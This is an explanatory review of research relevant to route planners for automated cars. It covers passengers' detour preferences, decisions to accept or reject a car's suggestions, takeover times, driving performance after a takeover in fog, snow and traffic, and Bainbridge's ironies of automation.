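To use such a planner on real roads, a carmaker would have to estimate each passenger's trust during the trip. The simulator participants reported their trust by pressing buttons on the steering wheel, but few people would want to do that on every commute.

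### Planning a trip around automated stretches

Trust is not something passengers would normally enter into a navigation app. Hecht (2023), in *User-Centered Development of Interaction Concepts*, started instead from what people want to do on the way. In a workshop, two usability experts and three members of the public drew up 13 requirements for a planner. They wanted to:

- choose between arriving on time and having long uninterrupted stretches of automated driving
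- set a minimum length below which an automated stretch does not count
- protect one important activity from interruption, whatever it does to the travel time
- compare routes easily and spend as little time as possible on planning.

Some of these requirements differ from the goals in the mathematical models. A planner that minimises manual driving time would rate six 5-minute automated stretches the same as one 30-minute stretch, but a passenger with a 25-minute video call could use only the longer one. To keep the call uninterrupted, a planner has to track when each automated stretch begins and ends.

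Hecht and colleagues developed an Android app that lets users ask for a fast route, a large share of automated driving or few changes between driving modes. Users can also request automated driving for a particular time slot. In the final test, 23 people completed six planning tasks and gave the app an average score of 81 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They also said they would be likely to use it.

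The test covered only the planning, and nobody drove the routes. The app generated the automated stretches at random because no public data on automated driving existed for the roads. Hecht notes that it remains untested whether planning ahead changes people's behaviour on the road, for example by making them readier to put a task aside for a takeover. The app would probably be most useful when the forecasts are reliable and automation covers a moderate share of roads, since there would be little to plan if the car could drive itself almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

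Hecht expects users to mind a forecast error least if an automated stretch is shorter than planned but they arrive early, and most if they have to drive unexpectedly and also arrive late. A planner could therefore prefer a route with a reliable 20-minute automated stretch to one whose stretch might last 30 minutes or fail completely.

Telling people about the uncertainty is harder. In one of Hecht's simulator studies, a symbol like a phone's signal bars showed 32 people how reliable the estimate of the remaining automated time was. The symbol did not improve their ratings of the system, and most preferred the display without it.

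Showing passengers in advance when the car can drive itself seems to help them. In *The effects of displaying availability sections of an automated driving function*, 54 people spent about 50 minutes on a simulated motorway, and the car could drive itself for 34 of those minutes. They earned points for finishing tasks such as quizzes, videos and emails while the car drove. Every participant could see how long the current stretch of automated driving would last, but two of the three groups could also see all later stretches, on either a map or a bar. These two groups scored an average of 269 out of 340 points, compared with 226 for the third group. They also rated the automated system more highly, at 1.38 compared with 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Ratings of usability and workload did not differ significantly.

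The route and the takeovers were the same for everyone, so the extra points came from better timing. The scoring probably increased the benefit, since an unfinished task earned nothing. Even so, a planner that shows when the takeovers will come might make a trip more useful without adding distance.

### How many extra minutes people say they would accept

Lehtonen, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging in Activities while in an Automated Car*, asked people directly about detours. The survey, from 2021, covers 7,769 people in eight European countries. They read a description of a Level 3 car and imagined a longer route on which it could drive itself. They then stated how much extra time they would accept compared with driving manually:

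| Length of manual trip | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes (19%) | 10 minutes (33%) | 14 minutes (46%) |
| 120 minutes | 14 minutes (12%) | 25 minutes (21%) | 40 minutes (33%) |

These are estimates from a statistical model of the answers. A large number of people would not accept any extra time at all.

If 40 minutes in an automated car are as acceptable as 30 minutes of driving, each automated minute is 75% as burdensome to the passenger as a minute of driving. For the two-hour trip, the figure is about 83%. The Amsterdam simulation assumed 80%, which is between the two.

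The commuter in the first section can use these figures too. The direct road takes 25 minutes, with an average of 6 minutes of manual driving, while the motorway takes 30 minutes and is almost entirely automated. If each automated minute counts as 0.75 minutes of manual driving, the direct road is equivalent to 6 + 19 × 0.75 = 20.25 minutes of manual driving, and the motorway to 30 × 0.75 = 22.5. The direct road is therefore better unless the commuter finds each takeover at least as unwelcome as another 1.5 minutes of manual driving, since the motorway avoids about 1.5 takeovers.

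The survey question compared automated with manual driving and did not vary the number of takeovers, so it cannot show how that number affects people's preferences. Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler (2020) come closer in *The Effects of a Predictive HMI and Different Transition Frequencies*. They found that more frequent changes between automated and manual driving increased people's workload and lowered their acceptance of the system. According to Hecht's later summary, participants were also positive about longer drives with fewer changes. To measure how much extra distance people would accept to avoid a takeover, researchers could offer them routes that differ only in length and in the number of separate stretches into which the manual driving is divided.

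How much extra travel people accept depends partly on what they plan to do in the car. In the survey by Lehtonen and colleagues, those who expected to read, eat, use digital media or talk to fellow passengers accepted longer detours, but an interest in resting had no effect. An interest in working mattered only among people willing to accept the longest detours. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that car commuters inclined to work or study on the way would accept longer commutes. Among public transport users, however, those least likely to work or study were willing to accept large increases. Slides from the European Hi-Drive project, which the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) published, also suggest that being able to work may encourage longer commutes.

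These answers concern imagined trips, and experience may change them. Wong, Saxena and Dixit (2018), in *A Study of Route Choice Behavior of Drivers in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave people the same kind of route choices with and without a simulated automated drive beforehand. Participants put a lower value on saving time when the car drove itself, and the reduction was greater after the simulated drive. The reduction also differed between high and low earners.

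Other evidence, however, suggests that people mind time in a driverless car more than time spent driving. In *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time?*, Americans chose between driving their own car and using a ride-hailing service. METRO Magazine reports that they considered time in the ride-hailing car at least 13% less costly than time spent driving, but 15% more costly than driving when the researchers said the car was driverless. For people with that view, automation does not make up for the extra time on a longer route, and a planner that treated automated minutes as less costly than driving would keep suggesting routes they dislike.

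### Accepting or rejecting the car's suggestion

A passenger can also refuse a route that the planner suggests. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how people respond to a car's suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people in China to rate the possible outcomes from −10 to 10, assuming the suggestion was correct. For routes, the average ratings were:

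| Person's choice | Car suggests longer route | Car suggests shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| Longer route | 4.15 | −1.92 |
| Shorter route | −0.22 | 3.59 |

The longer route in this scenario could be faster because of traffic or roadworks on the shorter one. If the car's suggestions are correct with probability p, following its advice to take the longer route has an expected value of

p × 4.15 + (1 − p) × (−1.92).

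At 90% accuracy, following the suggestion scores 3.54 and ignoring it scores 0.16. By these ratings, people should follow the suggestion whenever it is more than about 56% likely to be correct. The same calculation gives a threshold of 79% when the car says there is no need to avoid a collision. People may therefore accept a route from a planner that is not accurate enough for them to trust in an emergency.

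Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of 54 people in a simulator to compare the model with actual decisions. Without a time limit, participants took 3.5 seconds on average, and the value of their choices was 15% below the best possible. With limits of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, the shortfall grew to 24%, 38% and 49%. People in a hurry also made more cautious choices about routes and overtaking, whatever the car suggested.

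Participants answered by pressing a key and never saw the consequences, so the experiment measured decisions rather than physical takeovers. The decision times are still a good reason for a planner to suggest a detour early. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 105 metres in the 3.5 seconds that people needed to decide, and a passenger who is reading would need more time to look up and understand the choice.

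Zhang and colleagues propose that a car could make some decisions by itself when it predicts that the person will agree. Participants in Hecht's workshop, however, wanted the planner to wait for their consent before changing a route during a trip, unless they had explicitly allowed it to keep optimising. A passenger could give that permission before setting off, for example by allowing any detour of up to 5 minutes that avoids a takeover.

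## Experiments on how long people need to resume control

In experiments, people take an average of about 2.7 seconds to start driving when an automated car needs them to. This figure combines group averages that range from under a second to about 20 seconds, so whether a passenger can take over in time may depend on the passenger and the road. A route planner that uses only the probability of a takeover does not account for this variation.

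### A takeover in the simulator

Most of these experiments take place in a driving simulator. The volunteer sits in the driving seat and does something else, such as reading or playing a phone game, while the car drives itself along a motorway. Then an alarm sounds because something is blocking the lane ahead. The volunteer has to look up and brake or steer before the time budget runs out, and the simulator records how long this takes.

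*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) summarises an experiment by Melcher and colleagues. Volunteers were playing a quiz on a mobile phone when the car requested a takeover. The car then drove itself for another 10 seconds as it approached a stopped vehicle. The volunteers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to respond, with a median of 3.5 seconds. At the test speed of 100 km/h, the car covers 97 metres in the median time and 186 metres in the longest.

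Researchers study what affects these times by changing one or two conditions and keeping the rest the same. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) had 40 drivers each complete four simulated drives, one for each combination of time budget (3 or 5 seconds) and traffic (light or heavy).

### When the clock stops

Researchers mostly agree on when to start timing but not on when to stop. Some stop when the person looks at the road, others when a hand touches the wheel, and others when the person first presses a pedal or turns the wheel. Favaro and colleagues list an experiment in which people were reading a magazine and faced no danger, so they had little reason to hurry. They looked up after about 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

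People can touch the wheel before they are ready to drive. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press a button to take over, then another 3.9 seconds to regain control of the vehicle, and in one case 21 seconds. The average takeover time was therefore about 3 seconds if measured to the button press, or 7 seconds if measured to when drivers regained control.

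One reason Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the first deliberate input is that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Hands-on-wheel times could therefore be similar on easy and difficult roads, which would make them less useful for planning.

### Why one average is 2.7 seconds and another 1.1

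In a June 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues report a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from published experiments and 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases from four manufacturers.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues calculated the first figure from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each of their 520 cases is the average for one group of people under one set of conditions, so the range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds describes group averages, and individual times vary more. The longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. The 520 cases include 62 averages from Level 2 driving and 34 from tests without a takeover request, in which people reacted to the hazard itself. Some of the studies measured the time until a person pressed a button.

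The manufacturers' cases come from Californian road tests between 2014 and 2017, which Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that companies had to report how long the human driver took to resume control in those years. The four companies' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A simple average of these would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the figure of 1.14 must be weighted towards companies with more cases.

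Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the first year of the records, which cover trained test drivers watching the road rather than passengers reading a book. After system failures, Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to resume control, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84. Dixit and colleagues point out that this is close to the time people need to brake in an ordinary test car.

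The time was also measured differently, from the alert until the driver "assumed manual control", which need not mean a deliberate turn of the wheel. A driver who is watching the road may also notice the problem before the alert starts the timing.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that helps to explain the gap between 2.72 and 1.14 seconds. For an urgent request with a sound, it predicts 2.15 seconds for people looking at something else in a car at Level 3 or above, and about 1.5 seconds for people at Level 2 with no such distraction. Urgency and attention could therefore explain most of the gap, and practice may explain some of the rest.

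Liang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. This comparison is weak evidence about simulators because the drivers differed so much. In the meta-analysis, simulator realism had no significant effect, but only five of the 129 studies used a real car. For a passenger reading in a Level 3 car, the experiments are still a better guide than the manufacturers' figure.

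### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that other differences between studies did not affect the result. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time:

| Comparison | Change |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Task on a hand-held device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
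| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover that people could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

**Urgency.** People take longer when they have more time. This does not mean that a long time budget is dangerous, because they use only a small part of the extra time. Liang and colleagues list an experiment at 60 km/h by Wu and colleagues that shows this well:

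| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. Someone given 15 seconds to take over may check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency, and some of the fastest responses involve dangerously hard braking or steering.

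**Hand-held and mental tasks.** Using a hand-held phone delays people much more than using a dashboard screen, probably because they must first put the phone down and move their arms. Purely mental tasks seem to delay them less. Liang and colleagues write that mentally demanding tasks in particular tend to lengthen takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results the review lists, a phone conversation added only 0.15 seconds on average across six combinations of age group and traffic. A conversation may still affect how well people drive afterwards.

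**Traffic.** Körber and colleagues found a larger effect of traffic than the meta-analysis did. Takeovers took about 0.95 seconds longer with at least 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane than with 10 or fewer, and most of the increase had already occurred at medium density. Drivers must check whether the next lane is free before steering around an obstacle, so the same lane closure will probably take longer to handle at rush hour than at night.

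**Age.** The evidence does not show that older people are consistently slower. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference, while another experiment in the review found averages of 4.33 seconds for older drivers and 3.61 for younger ones who had been reading. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect across six studies, although most compared groups far apart in age, such as 20- and 70-year-olds. Older drivers have slower reflexes, but they may take over more cautiously or become less absorbed in other tasks.

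**Type of warning.** A symbol on a screen is easy to miss. Favaro and colleagues used both a sound and an icon on the central console in a simulator experiment with 40 people, and half of the participants said they had not seen the icon. Once a request includes a sound or a vibration, refining the signal further seems to make little difference to takeover time. Signals that also indicate where the hazard is did not make people faster on average, though they might help them choose the right response.

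People responded one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, so the average of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates the time for a first takeover. A route planner that succeeds in avoiding takeovers gives its passengers little practice, so each remaining takeover may be more like a first one.

The model by Zhang and colleagues combines these effects by multiplying them. It starts from 2.15 seconds for a passenger who is looking at a screen when the situation is urgent. Holding the device raises the prediction to 2.7 seconds, and having to allow for other traffic raises it to 3.3 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, it rises to 5.2 seconds.

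### Drowsy and sleeping passengers

Sleep could cause much longer delays, but there is little evidence on this. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their comparisons across studies because many papers had no data on it. The closest result is the extra 1.19 seconds for people with their eyes closed, which comes from at most five studies. Those people may have been awake, so the figure does not show how long it takes to wake up and drive.

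Liang and colleagues separate drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from hard mental work or monotony. A fatigued person may not be sleepy, but both conditions leave fewer mental resources for working out what is happening on the road. A passenger who has sat through two hours of automated motorway driving may therefore respond slowly even if they stayed awake.

It would be unsafe for a route planner to assume that a sleeping passenger needs only a second or two more than an awake one. Until there are reliable measurements, the planner could assume that a sleeping passenger will not respond in time to a sudden request. Someone who wants to sleep would then need a route, or at least a long stretch of one, on which the car can either drive itself the whole way or stop safely without help.

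### How many drivers a time budget misses

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Most takeover times are fairly short, but a few are very long, and these few matter most for safety.

A small calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues found that mean takeover times were about 1.123 times the median in studies that reported both. In a lognormal distribution,

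mean / median = e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the spread of the logarithms. The ratio of 1.123 gives a σ of 0.48 and a median of 2.42 seconds. The standard deviation is then 1.4 seconds, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.8 in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

Drivers also need time to act after their first input. According to the review, Li, Wang and colleagues tested margins of 3 to 6 seconds and found that at least 4 were necessary to keep collisions below their chosen limit. The last column uses this figure:

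| Time budget | Drivers per 1,000 who take longer than the budget | Drivers per 1,000 who have less than 4 s left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 405 | 1,000 |
| 5 s | 66 | 967 |
| 7 s | 14 | 328 |
| 10 s | 2 | 30 |
| 15 s | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

With a mean time to resume control of 2.72 seconds, a budget of 7 seconds, which is common in experiments, leaves a third of drivers in this example with less than the 4-second margin. Small changes in the mean also have a large effect on how many drivers miss the 7-second budget altogether. If the mean rises by a fifth to 3.25 seconds, as the model predicts for someone holding a device in traffic, that number rises from 14 to 33.

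Actual takeover times could be longer than the measured ones, because studies usually leave people who never respond out of the average, and a lognormal curve fitted to alert volunteers cannot predict how often someone will be asleep. Even trained test drivers must sometimes have taken far longer than average, since the Mercedes-Benz times had a mean of 0.84 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show which time budget would be safe.

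### A predicted takeover time plus a buffer

Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that adapts to the person and the situation, rather than a fixed one. It consists of a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The car would predict the takeover time from information such as the traffic, the position of the person's hands and feet, and where they are looking. The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to deal with the situation. A passenger holding a phone would therefore receive an earlier request to take over than one watching the road.

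Liang and colleagues estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting the typical takeover time in each of ten experiments from the recommended budget. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so the buffer made up more than two thirds of the budget. If the drivers in the example above had a budget equal to their mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds plus this buffer, about 4 in 1,000 would exceed it and about 83 in 1,000 would have less than 4 seconds left.

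The figure of 6 seconds is uncertain. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest or only one researchers tested, so a longer one might have worked better. One experiment recommended 15 seconds, and without it the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds.

Predicting how long a passenger will need is also circular, because people take longer to resume control when the time budget is longer. If the predicted time is 2 seconds and the car adds 6, the passenger may take 3 instead. The prediction therefore has to include the planned budget. The effect levelled off in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so the problem seems manageable.

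*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a study of which time budgets and buffers drivers prefer at different takeover times, and recommends adding a buffer to the predicted time.

Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as people get more time to resume control, reach a peak and then slowly decline. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline. People given little time tend to overreact, and Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

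The harm from long budgets is less certain. Huang and Pitts warned that people may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, with little gain in safety beyond that. But older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues present their curve as a hypothesis for future experiments and attribute its decline at long budgets mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. Too long a budget probably reduces comfort and automated driving time somewhat, which is less serious than the crash that too short a budget can cause.

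The suitable time for resuming control also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

### Early and late requests on a route

An adaptive budget works only if the car detects the problem early enough. In the first section's example of lane markings that end 210 metres ahead, the passenger gets at most 7 seconds at motorway speed, even if the car predicts that they need 12. A planner can help by choosing roads where the car can identify its limits in advance.

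Suppose two roads each have a 10% chance of a takeover. On the first, the cause would be roadworks that the highway authority reports several minutes ahead. On the second, it would be faded lane markings that the car discovers 7 seconds before it reaches them. The takeover probabilities are equal, but in the example above about a third of the takeovers on the second road would leave the driver with less than 4 seconds. A planner could include this difference by giving each possible takeover the cost

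p × (c + q × h),

where p is the takeover probability, c the inconvenience of any takeover, q the chance that it is rushed, and h the extra cost of a rushed one. If c is 25 km of travel and h is 100 km, the first road's risk counts as 2.5 km and the second's as 5.8 km. The planner would then accept a detour of up to 3.3 km to use the first road. The choice of h is a judgement about safety, and takeover times alone cannot settle it.

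A slower road can also reduce the risk without changing the takeover probability. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the same 210 metres give the passenger 10.5 seconds. The number of drivers with less than 4 seconds left falls from 328 to 20 per 1,000. Even if the extra time raises the mean takeover time to 3.2 seconds, the number is only 43 per 1,000.

The car could announce that automated driving will end in five minutes but not ask the passenger to take over until much later. The passenger would have time to finish a message, put the phone away or wake up, and the request would be less likely to seem like a false alarm. The half-second gain from anticipation in the meta-analysis suggests that such notice helps, although it comes from only a few studies.

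When the place where automated driving will end is known, the planner can also choose where the passenger takes over. If automated driving must end at a busy junction, the car could issue the takeover request on the quiet stretch before it. The passenger would drive for slightly longer, but would not have to look for a gap in heavy traffic in the first few seconds at the wheel.

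## Experiments on how well people drive after a takeover

In a French driving simulator, 50 of 113 drivers collided with another vehicle after taking over, although all of them had responded to the request to do so. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had each driver read a text for about 6 minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the next lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot 3 seconds after the request.

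Most of the drivers who crashed hit the first of these faster cars, although they had time to stop behind the obstacle. A driver who responds in the average 2.7 seconds still has about 160 metres left at this speed and can stop in that distance by braking at about 3 m/s². Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and 22 merged between them.

The researchers chose this scenario because 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier version, which made it useful for studying what separates good takeovers from bad ones. The 44% crash rate is therefore not an estimate of the danger on real roads. One difference was awareness of other traffic, as drivers who avoided a crash were somewhat more accurate when asked afterwards where the surrounding vehicles had been.

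Drivers need time to become aware of hazards when they take over. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites an experiment in which drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had 6 seconds to take over and 29% when they had 3.

### How researchers judge a takeover

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, so researchers need other measures for what follows:

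| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time in which the car would have hit another if both had kept their speed |
| Lane position | How far the car strays from the middle of its lane, and how much this varies |
| Harsh control | The strongest braking, acceleration or sideways force |
| Crashes and near-crashes | Collisions, often counted together with takeovers whose minimum time to collision is below 1.5 seconds |
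| Stabilisation time | The time until steering, speed or another measure settles |

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the difference in speed. A car that is 30 metres behind another and 20 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover went and found no accepted standard among them. Different indicators can lead to opposite conclusions about the same takeover. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly may have a long minimum time to collision, which looks safe, but the ride is uncomfortable and a car close behind may have to brake hard too.

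### The first ten seconds at the wheel

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how long driving takes to settle after a takeover. They combined two simulator experiments, covering 58 drivers and 704 takeovers. On a 13 km city route, the drivers played a puzzle game on a phone and had to take over four times: for pedestrian crossings, for a lane change at a complicated junction, near a school and to park. An alarm sounded 5 seconds before automated driving ended.

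The researchers averaged each measure over short periods that began every 2 seconds after the takeover. They considered it stable from the first period that did not differ significantly from any later one:

| Measure | Time from takeover until stable |
|---|---|
| Braking, and looking at the road | About 2 s |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | About 6 s |
| Steering | About 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
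| Heart rate | 10 s or more |
| Skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal | Not stable when measurement ended |

These times start when the person takes over, not when the car makes its request. With an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, steering and speed would settle about 11 to 13 seconds after the request. Gruden and colleagues argue that the time budget should cover both phases, which would make it about twice as long as the 5 seconds they used in their experiments.

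That may be too strict, because changing lanes and parking require steering, and some of the variation probably came from good driving. The analysis also did not compare these drivers with people who had been driving all along. On the other hand, the last period began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so the method could miss slower changes.

In other experiments that Gruden and colleagues cite, the effects lasted longer. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took averages of 11.5 to 28.7 seconds across three experiments. In another experiment, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane.

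In an earlier experiment by Gruden and colleagues, some drivers never reached stable driving. They took over by pressing the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. Judged by takeover time alone, they might seem to have responded quickly and successfully. The researchers therefore proposed that the car keep giving warnings after the person has taken control.

A route planner could use these times to estimate how much quiet road a takeover needs before a busy junction. If the driver's speed takes 10 seconds to settle, that is about 300 metres at motorway speed. Two takeovers in quick succession may also be worse than two that are further apart. Heart rate can stay raised for almost a minute after a takeover, and Gruden and colleagues suspect that people react less well to a new problem while they are still stressed. One longer manual stretch might therefore be safer than two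 short ones separated by a minute of automated driving, even though it involves more manual driving.

### Light fog and the distance to the car ahead

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested takeovers in light fog. Thirty people watched videos while their simulated car followed another at 80 km/h, and each completed 18 takeovers. Visibility was either more than 1,000 metres or 140 metres, and the gap to the car ahead was 2, 3 or 4 seconds. When the takeover request came, the car ahead kept its speed, braked gently (2 m/s²) or braked hard (4 m/s²).

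Fog hardly changed the mean of 3.12 seconds that drivers took to press the takeover button (3.15 seconds compared with 3.10 in clear weather), and neither did the gap or the braking. What did change was the control time, from then until the first real input at the wheel or pedals:

| Condition | Mean control time |
|---|---|
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 5.29 s |
| Car ahead brakes gently | 3.65 s |
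| Car ahead brakes hard | 2.72 s |
| Gap of 2 s | 3.35 s |
| Gap of 3 s | 4.23 s |
| Gap of 4 s | 4.09 s |

Drivers apparently pressed the button at their own pace and only then worked out how urgent the situation was.

When the car ahead braked hard, drivers took control sooner but were in more danger. The odds of a minimum time to collision below 1.5 seconds were 2.8 times as high as under gentle braking. These odds were 81% lower with a 4-second gap than with a 2-second gap, and 78% lower if the driver's first response was to brake. Each extra second of control time raised the odds by 24%. Twelve collisions occurred in the 360 takeovers in which the car ahead braked.

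The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, because the published figures are not quite consistent. The median minimum time to collision was 1.44 seconds, so more than half of the takeovers should count as risky, but the statistical model implies that only about a quarter do.

At 80 km/h, even the 4-second gap is only 89 metres, so drivers could always see the car ahead and its brake lights. The experiment therefore does not show that fog is harmless. According to the paper, heavier fog still needs testing.

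### Thick fog, snow and rain

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, report a simulator experiment in Newcastle that went further. Each of 76 drivers took over in four kinds of weather to avoid a stationary car. They had 20 seconds, on either a city road at 30 mph (48 km/h) or a motorway at 60 mph (97 km/h). In fog, however, they could see only 100 metres, so on the motorway the obstacle came into view less than 4 seconds before they would reach it:

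| Weather | Visibility | Time with obstacle in view, motorway | Hasty takeovers | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 20 s | 3 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Rain | 400 m | 15 s | 7 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Snow | 200 m | 7.5 s | 15 of 76 | 23 of 76 |
| Fog | 100 m | 3.7 s | 15 of 76 | 50 of 76 |

The third column assumes that the car keeps its speed. In a hasty takeover, the person steers or uses a pedal before their hands, feet and eyes are all in position for driving.

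The 20-second budget was long compared with those in the previous section, yet two thirds of the takeovers in fog ended in a crash or near-crash. An early request gives people time to put down what they are reading, but it does not help them see the hazard. A real car would probably slow down in fog, which would keep the obstacle in view for longer. But the simulator left out slippery roads, so rain and snow could be more dangerous than these results suggest. Li and colleagues recommend Level 4 cars for snow and fog because these cars can reach safety without the driver.

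The differences are large enough to reverse a route planner's choice. Suppose a takeover is sure to happen in clear weather on one route and has a 10% chance of happening in fog on another. At the rates in this experiment, the clear route would produce about 13 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 trips and the foggy route about 66. The ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a single event in clear weather, but a planner that counts all takeovers equally would choose the foggy route, which is clearly the wrong choice here.

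### Traffic, bends and roadworks

Dense traffic makes the manoeuvre harder as well as slower, as the collisions in the French experiment show. A meta-analysis that Schnebelen and colleagues cite also found that drivers did better when the road was empty, when they had plenty of time, and when they had trained beforehand.

The type of hazard also affects how people drive after a takeover. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers completed the takeover manoeuvre significantly faster, and at a higher speed, when they met a crash scene than when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. Unlike a stationary obstacle, a pedestrian may keep moving while the driver decides what to do. Takeovers in town may therefore need more room than the motorway experiments suggest.

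Bends are harder to assess because many experiments avoid them. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in nine takeovers at different traffic densities, but used only straight roads to reduce simulator sickness. The fog experiment also took place on a straight motorway. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) included sensor failures on left and right bends, a bend without lane markings and two construction zones.

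Planners have little evidence about how well people drive after a takeover on the roads where takeovers are likely. A car on a straight road may stay in its lane for a while if the driver hesitates for a second, but on a bend the driver must steer correctly from the first moment. It would therefore be unwise to apply results from straight motorways to a winding road.

### Older and inexperienced drivers

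The experiments in the previous section showed no consistent effect of age on takeover time, but age may have more effect on how well people drive afterwards. In the Newcastle experiment, drivers aged 60 and over had a crash or near-crash in 28% of their takeovers, compared with 21% for drivers aged 35 and under. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, note that studies often find worse driving among older people after a takeover, especially if they were busy with another task.

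Driving experience has a more consistent effect. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, experienced drivers take over about as fast as novices but drive better afterwards. In their own experiment, people who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to avoid a collision, as were those with better spatial memory and hand-eye coordination. A model using these and two other test results predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of drivers. Simply predicting success for every driver would have been correct for 56%, so the tests are a weak basis for deciding who may use a Level 3 car.

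*Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), points out that most research on automation has assumed that drivers already have experience. Someone who learns to drive in a highly automated car may never gain the skills that volunteers in today's simulator experiments already have.

### Bainbridge's argument about rare takeovers

A planner that avoids takeovers also gives people less practice for the takeovers that remain. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then rely on the same operator when the automation fails.

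Her argument begins with manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who must act suddenly doesn't have that time and can base decisions only on minimal information.

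Having a person watch the automation does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, though this raises the question of who will notice if the alarm fails. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

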